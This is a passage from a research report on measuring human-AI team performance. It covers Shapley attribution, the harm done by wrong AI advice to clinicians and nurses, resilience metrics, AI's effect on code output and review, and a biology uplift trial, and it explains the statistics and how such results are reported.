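The averages are Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them for dividing what a group achieves among its members. They always add up to the total gain, here 20 points. A change that never affects the score gets zero, and two changes with identical effects get equal shares.

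The separate effects, −2 and 4, add up to two points. The other 18 appear only when the team has both changes, and the Shapley value assigns nine of them to each change. This equal split is a convention, and the data don't show that half of the interaction is due to the AI.

The value of 7 also does not predict the effect of buying the AI, which never adds exactly seven points in this example. An organisation that can make only one change should compare the first steps and choose training, which gains four points, over the AI, which loses two. An organisation that has already trained its staff can expect 16 points from the AI. The Shapley value is the right average only for someone who does not know whether the staff have been trained and thinks both possibilities equally likely.

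The shares depend on what the researchers count as one change. If they count the new AI and its new screen as two changes, training's share can change even though the team's scores stay the same. The shares also depend on the starting point, since a team with experienced users would have a different base score and different gains.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires results for every combination of changes, which means four conditions for two changes, eight for three and 32 for five. The comparison of repairs to the captioning system covers five of the eight combinations of its three parts, so its results are not enough to calculate exact Shapley values. Researchers who cannot test all combinations can at least test the pairs they expect to interact.

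Sampling error also has to be small enough for the contributions to be interpretable. With 400 independent decisions in each condition, the better AI's −2-point effect with untrained users would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true effect could be slightly positive. The 18-point interaction would have a standard error of about 4.7 points and would be hard to attribute to chance.

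### Tracing the effect of one decision

Component replacement estimates average effects over many cases. After a patient is harmed, a hospital may instead want to know what would have happened to that patient if one decision had been different, and why.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to calculate this when people and AI systems make a series of decisions. In its main example, a simulated clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At step 10, the clinician follows the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually fails. The researchers estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overruled the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

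The different decision would have changed both the patient's condition and everything that the clinician and the AI did afterwards. The method separates these effects in two steps:

1. Leave the treatment at step 10 as it was, but have the clinician and the AI act from then on as they would have after giving vasopressors. The chance of success becomes 37.4%.
2. Let the vasopressors also affect the patient directly. The chance rises by another 44.6 points, to 82%.

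The later decisions therefore account for 45.6% of the effect, and the changes in the patient's condition for 54.4%. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the decisions' share between the clinician and the AI. It divides the share from the patient's condition among the patient's successive states, according to how much the chance events at each state contribute to the uncertainty about the effect.

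The order matters here as well. If the researchers had let the drugs act first while the clinician and the AI repeated their actual decisions, the split might have been different. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that the two effects do not always add up to the total when each is measured separately, starting from what actually happened. The effects in their formula do add up to the total because the formula fixes an order.

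The percentages also depend on assumptions that nobody can check from patient records alone. Two models of a disease can fit the same records equally well and still give different answers about what would have happened to a patient under another treatment. To choose between them, the method assumes that chance events at different points are independent. It also assumes noise monotonicity, which roughly means that if one patient's luck is better than another's under one treatment, it cannot be worse under a different treatment. A drug that helps exactly those patients whom ventilation harms would violate this assumption.

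Independence could fail in a hospital because a tired clinician may make several poor decisions in a row for the same hidden reason. The model also has each agent respond only to the current state, so it leaves out a clinician's memory of earlier bad advice unless the state includes it. The researchers tested the method in a sepsis simulator and a simple grid world, where they knew the rules. In a hospital, someone would first have to estimate how patients respond to treatment and how clinicians respond to advice, and errors in either estimate would change the shares. "Environment" has a narrower meaning in this method than elsewhere in this report. It covers the patient's changing condition, so the effects of a confusing screen or a short-staffed shift would show up in the clinician's share.

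## Testing teams when the AI is wrong

Hospitals usually trace a harmful decision after it has hurt a patient. Researchers can look for these decisions earlier by giving people wrong AI advice in an experiment and measuring how much worse they do. Average scores from ordinary use are a poor substitute because a good AI is seldom wrong, so its errors barely affect the average.

### How the average depends on the error rate

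Suppose radiologists working alone are right about 80% of scans, including those that the AI gets wrong. With the AI, they are right about 90% of scans when its advice is right and 40% when its advice is wrong. If e is the share of scans with wrong advice,

joint accuracy = (1 − e) × 90% + e × 40%.

| Share of wrong advice | Joint accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | +9 points |
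| 10% | 85% | +5 points |
| 20% | 80% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | −15 points |

The radiologists respond to right and wrong advice in the same way in every row, and only the mix of cases differs. The AI improves the average as long as it is wrong less often than

gain with right advice ÷ (gain with right advice + loss with wrong advice) = 10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%.

If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans, the team makes 110 errors per 1,000 scans, while the radiologists alone would make 200. But on the 20 scans where the AI is wrong, the team makes 12 errors, while the radiologists alone would make 4. The hospital still gains overall unless an error on those scans does more than about 12 times as much harm as an error elsewhere.

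Breast screening may be an example of this. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a Swedish trial with 105,934 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when AI supported the readers and 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. In a small eye-tracking study, ten British readers examined cancers that an AI had missed, and found a median of 71% of them without AI and 39% with it. The two results are compatible because the trial's figures combine the AI's successes and failures, while the smaller study's figures cover only failures.

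Average accuracy can stay the same even when people's responses to AI errors change. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow an AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* therefore recommends reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately.

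### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University test how human-AI teams perform when the AI's advice is good, mediocre or poor, a method they call Joint Activity Testing. They began developing it in 2020 and published a large experiment using it in npj Digital Medicine in 2025.

According to Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive-care patients, rating their concern about each one from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

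Every display showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions:

- no AI help
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

The researchers summarise the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) and describe the AI's performance as strong, mediocre or poor, without giving figures for the range. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The university's release gives these results as 50% to 60% and over 100%.

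These percentages are not changes in accuracy, which can't fall by more than 100%. The researchers compare the change in participants' concern with how well they could tell emergencies from other patients without AI. For example, suppose participants without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, so that the ratings no longer distinguished the two groups. A 120% loss would reverse it, with participants slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger. (The researchers' own analysis also adjusted for clinical experience.)

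Both ranges describe extremes, and an average would have hidden the harm from highly misleading predictions. For example, if an AI's predictions were highly misleading for one patient in five and highly accurate for the rest, average performance would still improve by about 26%, using the middle of each range (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 108).

The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses working alone found easy. The two could work well together, because one is often right when the other is wrong. But misleading predictions led participants to treat emergencies as non-emergencies and the reverse, and the researchers' later analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

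Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. If he is right, the interface caused part of the failure, and repeating the experiment with a less prominent bar would show how much.

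### Plotting performance against difficulty

The method's main output is a graph of the team's performance at each level of challenge. Ohio State's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these Joint Performance Graphs and says they can expose brittleness, a collapse in performance as conditions get harder. In a test of AI advice, the level of challenge can be how misleading the advice is.

Suppose two teams are each right 75% of the time in a test where a quarter of the advice is wrong. The first is right 75% of the time whether the advice is right or wrong, while the second is right 95% of the time with right advice and 15% with wrong advice. On the graph, the first team's line is flat and the second team's falls steeply as the share of wrong advice grows. Adding a line for people without AI shows how poor the advice can get before a team would do better without it.

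If the second team's line on the graph drops only when the AI is badly wrong, designers can concentrate on helping people recognise those failures. Morey, Rayo and Woods prefer this to fixing each fault that a test reveals, because no test finds every fault and a fix can create new ones.

Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help predict how a team will respond in untested situations. This is the paper's most ambitious claim, and the experiment with nurses gives it limited support. With 462 participants, the results for the ten patients are fairly precise, but only a few of those patients had very misleading predictions. The loss might be smaller for a patient whose emergency looks more obvious.

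### The Resilience Stress Test

In that experiment, the quality of the advice varied from patient to patient. An AI can also get worse after people have learned to trust it, for example when a hospital installs a new scanner that produces unfamiliar images. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a Resilience Stress Test that covers both situations. The framework comes from a new single-author preprint, and all its evidence comes from reanalysing earlier studies.

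For a lasting decline, researchers record how well people do before the AI gets worse and compare all later scores with this baseline:

- Relative performance is the score in a given period divided by the baseline.
- Depth of loss is 1 minus the lowest relative performance.
- Accumulated loss is the average shortfall below 1 over the whole period after the change. Scores above the baseline count as no loss and do not cancel out earlier losses.
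- Recovery is the first lasting return to a chosen share of the baseline, such as 90%.

Depth and accumulated loss can differ greatly. Suppose two people fall to 30% of their baseline, and one recovers fully after the first of four equal periods while the other never does. Both have a depth of loss of 0.70, but the first person's accumulated loss is 0.175 and the second's is 0.70.

Liu applied the measures to an experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which 100 people made 30 decisions about chess moves with AI advice. In one group, the AI was right 80% of the time at first and 20% of the time after the twentieth decision.

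| Decisions | Right final choices | Relative performance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (baseline) | 69.6% | 1.00 | – |
| 21–25 | 20.8% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 26–30 | 32.8% | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The depth of loss is 0.70, and the accumulated loss is the average of the two shortfalls, or 0.615. Performance improved by 12 points between the last two periods, so people had begun to adapt. But only four of the 48 people (8.3%) whose baseline was high enough for an individual calculation had returned to 90% of that baseline by the end. These individual results are rough because each of the last two periods had only five decisions.

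People also chose a move before seeing the advice, and the quality of these initial choices did not change detectably. The sudden fall therefore came from the advice, not from harder positions or fatigue.

These numbers depend on the baseline, which here was performance with a good AI. Suppose someone is right 50% of the time alone and 70% with good advice. If the advice becomes bad and this person rejects all of it, they fall back to 50%. The test would record a loss of 0.29 (1 − 50 ÷ 70), although the bad advice never misled them. With unaided performance as the baseline, the loss would be zero. Liu allows either baseline. The good-AI baseline captures everything that users lose when a good AI fails, while the unaided baseline captures only the harm that bad advice does.

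### Single cases of wrong advice

When wrong advice is mixed with right advice, Liu uses only the cases where the AI is wrong and subtracts people's accuracy before they see the advice from their accuracy afterward. RSR is instead roughly the ratio of the two.

| Study | Participants | Right before wrong advice | Right after it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 |
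| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 |
| Trip planning | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 |

The art and dermatology studies each used 24 cases, including five with wrong advice. The dermatology participants averaged 15.5 years' experience in the field, while the art participants were not experts. Experience may explain why the professionals lost less, but the tasks also differed, so Liu does not treat the comparison as a test of expertise.

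The trip-planning study shows why the initial answer matters. It had six conditions, which differed in task complexity and type of uncertainty. After wrong advice, accuracy ranged from 20.9% to 72.1% across conditions and differed significantly with complexity (p < 0.001). But the groups with low final accuracy had mostly started with low accuracy too. After Liu adjusted for this, the effect of complexity was much smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.12). Most of the apparent vulnerability to bad advice on complex tasks was therefore a difference in how well people did without help, which the final answers alone would not reveal. The remaining effect could be real or due to chance.

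In the fifth study, 249 people attempted two batches of logical reasoning problems, and some took a tutorial in between. Among the tutorial takers who had misjudged their performance on the first batch, the average size of the error fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Some of this fall may be regression to the mean, because people selected for a large error tend to have a smaller one next time.

The tutorial did not detectably change how often people were right after the AI gave wrong advice. The estimated effect was −1.4 points (95% interval −8.9 to 6.0), so the tutorial may have helped modestly or done some harm. A company that measured only how well employees judged themselves would have called the training a success without learning whether it protected them from the AI's mistakes.

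The five studies had 1,074 participants in total. Their results show that the measures can separate a drop caused by bad advice from low initial skill, but give weaker evidence that the test can rank interfaces or people. Liu examined the data while developing the method, and so gives more weight to effect sizes and consistent patterns than to any one significance test. Each person in the art and dermatology studies saw only five cases of wrong advice, so an individual's score would also be very uncertain. Liu leaves both problems to future studies that choose their measures in advance and include more wrong advice.

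### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

Researchers often invent the AI's wrong advice or make it far more common than it would be in practice. Dratsch and colleagues did both in their mammography experiment, which used a simulated AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* argues that such an experiment can show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening.

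Tests could exaggerate the harm from wrong AI advice if participants face no consequences for mistakes. In a series of face-matching experiments, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found a steep drop in performance whenever the AI was wrong. It notes that participants faced no consequences for mistakes, so they may have had little reason to check the advice.

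The high error rate could bias the results in the other direction, because people may check less when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one condition, where 10% of images contained a target, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets. If people notice AI errors in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of them in a hospital than in an experiment full of errors.

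In that case, adjusting an experiment's average to a hospital's error rate would make the team look better than it is. To check this, researchers could randomly assign people to see errors in 2%, 10% or 30% of cases and compare their accuracy on the same wrong suggestions. The 2% group would need many more cases.

Researchers can use a real model's mistakes instead of inventing wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. A trained model predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and the clinicians chose treatments. For conditions that the model tended to get wrong, treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50%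 when clinicians saw its wrong predictions (p < 0.001).

So real AI errors do harm too, not just invented ones. Their frequency was still artificial, because half of the cases with AI came from a set in which the model was wrong about at least one condition. Liu asks researchers to choose errors relevant to the intended use and report them alongside the score. That makes two tests comparable, but choosing realistic errors still requires records of how the AI fails in practice.

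### Ignoring all advice

A person who never listens to the AI loses nothing when its advice is wrong. On the before-and-after measure, this person's change would be zero, the same as for someone who checks every suggestion and rejects only the bad ones.

This problem occurred in the art study. People whose accuracy held up better under wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 cases where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.61). Many of those who looked resilient were probably resisting the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The relationship was weaker among the dermatology participants.

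Liu's reply is to report performance with right advice next to performance with wrong advice. An interface that makes people suspicious of everything would then show a smaller loss from wrong advice and a smaller gain from right advice. But one design can be better with right advice and another with wrong advice. Suppose one design gives 90% accuracy with right advice and 40% with wrong advice, and a more cautious design gives 86% and 70%. The first is better on average if the AI is wrong less than about 12% of the time (4 ÷ (4 + 30)), and the second is better above that. If mistakes after wrong advice do more harm than others, the threshold is lower.

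### Withholding doubtful advice

Because people find it hard to reject only the wrong advice, designers have tried withholding the AI's advice when it is likely to be wrong. Simulations of this approach usually assume that people who get no advice decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption by randomly assigning 134 of their clinicians to a version that hid all the model's wrong predictions and a few right ones, and told them that the model was leaving the decision to them. The other 125 saw every prediction.

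| For conditions with mostly wrong predictions | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its earlier level but did not reduce missed treatment. Every clinician in this group had confirmed beforehand that the lack of a prediction did not mean the patient was healthy. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still assumed it did, or that the conditions the model did show came to mind more easily. They think that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error for these patients, and that overall accuracy therefore understates the problem.

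Fatigue may account for part of the decline relative to working alone, since all clinicians did their three cases without AI first. It probably doesn't explain the difference between the two AI groups, which worked in the same order. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some of the harmful ones and hide more of the useful ones.

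## How published studies combine joint scores and stage measures

Researchers who study reliance on AI usually report a joint score along with some stage measures, but they often choose different ones. Raees and Papangelis counted the measures in the 22 experiments they reviewed:

| Measure | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
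| Under-reliance | 8 |
| How often people agree with the AI | 8 |
| How often people switch to the AI's answer | 8 |
| Accuracy when the initial judgement and the advice differ | 5 |

Only six experiments combined accuracy with both RAIR and RSR, and another six combined it with both over-reliance and under-reliance. Five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a participant who ignored all advice could appear to have good judgement. Stage measures are probably rarer in the wider field, because the reviewers left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching.

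Even measures with the same name can differ. For the invented Team C, over-reliance on wrong advice was 88% under the older approach and 25% under the narrower one. The formula in the review's appendix gives 12.5%, because it divides the number of right initial judgements that people gave up by the number of all disagreements, including those in which the advice was right. Two of the experiments use the term "beneficial over-reliance" for dropping a wrong answer in favour of right advice, which RAIR counts as a success.

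Attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative one in five and no clear effect in six. Some of this disagreement may come from the measures. The results are also limited evidence about professionals, since 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices.

### Lee's framework

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes a common set of measures for people who are learning to work with an AI system. For each case, software records the initial judgement, the advice, the final decision and the right answer, plus the person's confidence and the time taken where possible. Lee sorts the measures into four groups:

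- **Outcome:** the accuracy of the human, the AI and the team, and the team's distance from the either-right ceiling.
- **Reliance:** how often people accept right and wrong advice, how often they change their answers, and how long they take.
- **Safety:** right judgements that became wrong after advice, near-misses in high-risk cases, and how often people refer a case to someone else or reverse a decision.
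- **Learning:** how well confidence matches accuracy, and whether good reliance lasts and carries over to other tasks or newer versions of the AI.

The framework measures what people do rather than how much they say they trust the AI, and it follows them over time, which few experiments have done. Lee also pairs each measure with a remedy. For example, people who often accept wrong advice can practise on selected examples of the AI's known failures.

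Lee reports no experiment and calls the framework a starting point that needs validation in each field. It is therefore unknown whether the remedies work, or whether teams that score well are safer in use.

Lee's "reliance slope" is the share of right advice that people accept minus the share of wrong advice that they accept. A higher slope is meant to indicate better judgement of the AI, but the slope partly measures how good people are at the task without the AI. Suppose someone never looks at the advice in a yes-or-no task and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is. Their answers will match 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, which gives a slope of 0.60.

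Two other measures, "changed to wrong" in the reliance group and "AI-harm" in the safety group, always give the same number because both count right initial judgements that ended as wrong decisions. A study that reported both would seem to have two pieces of evidence when it had one. The count also does not prove that the AI caused the change, because people sometimes change their minds when they look at a case again. A comparison group that took a second look without AI would show how often that happens.

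### More code, few more releases

Software development passes through several stages that leave public records. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. Eventually someone publishes a release, a numbered version that people can use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the estimated effect of combining autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

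| Measure | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted commits would report a 180% rise, while one who counted releases would report 30%. Both figures can be correct, but releases are closer to what users care about.

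Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. If both count equally, which is a simplification, the formula is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is what the earlier stage delivers and H is the human work at the current stage, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the researchers' estimate that human work and AI output are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If AI doubles A while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies A by ten, output rises by 26%, and any further increase in A would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

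The model fits the pattern but doesn't prove that human work is the bottleneck. Releases would also lag if developers used the tools for experiments they never meant to publish. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so they may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. To check for this, the researchers matched people on their recent activity and ran the same analysis on tools without AI.

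Releases are also an intermediate outcome. The researchers examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, with sharp increases in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

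### A company that met its target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had turned a stage measure into a target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

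The company met the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of the increase came from AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Other methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

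Developers don't seem to have met the target through tricks. They could have split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The target measure nevertheless missed a large change in how the company checked its code:

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
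| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. Roughly 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, so the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold.

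It is unclear whether this was a bad trade. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals do not capture every defect or show how hard the code will be to maintain. The high merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because the review that decides what gets merged had become more automated.

He et al. cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They recommend setting targets for how much code humans review and how thoroughly they review it, alongside the target for output. A target only for the amount of code reviewed could fail in the same way, because reviewers can meet it by approving everything without comment. About half of the pull requests already received no human review beyond approval without comment.

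Companies disagree about whether to keep human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some see human review as the bottleneck, while others want humans to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that humans must not review code. To settle this dispute, companies would need to compare the faults that reach users, and the cost of fixing them, under different review rules, not just count reviews.

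### A trial with nine successes

A strict final outcome can also be uninformative if almost nobody achieves it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks.

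The main outcome was a composite endpoint in which a participant succeeded only by completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the language-model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

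The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the much lower rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models had no effect.

A composite endpoint can hide a real gain in one of its parts. Suppose three unrelated tasks have success rates of 60%, 30% and 30%. About 5.4% of people will complete all three (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.30). If AI raises the first rate to 75%, the composite rises only to 6.75%, or about one more success in a group of 77. The trial's composite may have hidden a gain in the same way. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without them, but few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

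A composite is still the right main outcome if the danger comes only from people who can complete every step. If too few participants do so, researchers can help by running a larger pilot first, allowing more time or recruiting more people. If they replace the composite with an easier task after seeing the results, they would be answering a different question.

Hong and colleagues kept their original outcome and added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence. Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect. These estimates are compatible with the result of 0.79 because all three are so imprecise. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had succeeded, so it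 is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a second finding.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, more people had succeeded with language models than without them. These results are not independent, because someone who never starts a task is also missing from every later step. One early difference between the groups can therefore produce differences at many later steps. The researchers' statistical model accounted for the order of the steps and gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the language models helped people get further.

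Getting further or starting sooner did not always mean doing better. People with language models requested their first materials earlier, but were about as likely as those without them to request the right ones. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results cannot rule out larger effects from current models.

### Choosing among many results

The risk of a false finding grows quickly with the number of measures. If a study tests k independent measures at the usual 5% level and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false positive is

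1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If no real effects exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 5% for one measure, 23% for five and 58% for 17, the number of rows in Lee's tables of measures. Stage measures often overlap, which usually lowers these figures but doesn't eliminate the added risk. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with five measures each needs a p-value below 0.01. Since a stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect, it is better to test a few well-chosen measures than to test everything and correct afterwards.

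The biology trial shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Among people who attended at least 90% of the sessions, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with language models and 62.5% without them (p = 0.025). A company could quote these figures to advertise its model to scientists, or quote the 5.2% and 6.6% for the core sequence to reassure a regulator. Both pairs are accurate, but neither is a fair summary by itself.

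The cell culture result is also weaker than it looks from its p-value. The analysis excluded people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and those who remained may differ between the two groups. With everyone included, the p-value was 0.059. Cell culture was also one of four tasks that the researchers tested separately, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

Readers can make these checks because Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began. They registered their analysis plan later, and they disclosed that they had lowered the success threshold for one core task after the trial. They settled both the plan and the new threshold before they knew who had been in which group. Without such records, readers could not tell whether a result was planned or chosen as the best of many.

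A stage measure can stand in for the outcome only if earlier experiments have shown that improving the measure reliably improves the outcome. Prespecifying the measure is not enough. The tutorial that made people better at judging their own reasoning, for instance, did not detectably protect them from wrong AI advice. Without such evidence, an organisation may spend its effort improving the stage measure alone. For example, it could reduce the time people take to respond to advice, one of Lee's measures, by encouraging them to respond without reading it.

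### A procedure for reporting

Two guidelines for clinical studies already cover parts of what a good report needs. Under CONSORT-AI (2020), researchers who run randomised trials should explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions and describe any analysis of its errors. Under DECIDE-AI (2022), which is for early tests in real clinics, they should report how often users agreed with the AI and why they departed from its recommendations. The evidence on joint scores and stage measures supports a somewhat stricter procedure:

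1. **Choose one joint outcome before collecting data.** State how much each kind of error counts, and estimate how many successes to expect if the task turns out to be harder than planned.
2. **Measure the human alone and the AI alone on the same cases.** Most experiments on generative AI have left out the AI alone. If the AI cannot do the task by itself, as in laboratory work, the study can still measure augmentation.
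3. **Name a few stage measures in advance.** Give the formula for each, the number of cases it uses and the decision it will inform. Label everything else as exploratory.
4. **Report results separately for right and wrong advice.** Include the AI's error rate in the study and, if known, in ordinary use.
5. **Run a replacement test before naming a cause.** This is the most expensive step, and a study that makes no causal claim can leave it out.

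The procedure fixes the measures in advance, but researchers can still search the data for anything else, including unexpected failures, as long as they test what they find on new cases before presenting it as established.

A report on radiologists who use AI advice could then fit its main results into a small table. These figures are invented:

| Share of scans read correctly | All scans | AI right (84% of scans) | AI wrong (16% of scans) |
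|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| AI alone | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 85% | 94% | 38% |
| Radiologists given correct advice on every scan | 93% | 94% | 85% |

Augmentation is five points. Synergy is one point, which might be chance in a small study. Right advice adds ten points on 84% of the scans, or 8.4 points overall. Wrong advice subtracts 21 points on the other 16%, or 3.4 points overall, which leaves the five-point augmentation.

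The last row shows the replacement test, in which the radiologists received correct advice on every scan. The joint score rose from 85% to 93%, so the AI's errors account for about eight of the team's 15 points of error. The radiologists did no better than before on scans where the advice had already been right, so there is no sign that the gain came from trusting the AI more. They still made seven errors per hundred scans with correct advice, and reducing those would require a change in how they use it.

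The same kind of test could check whether human review limits how much software teams release. A company could randomly give some teams more reviewers, leave their AI tools and targets unchanged, and compare how much working software each team releases.
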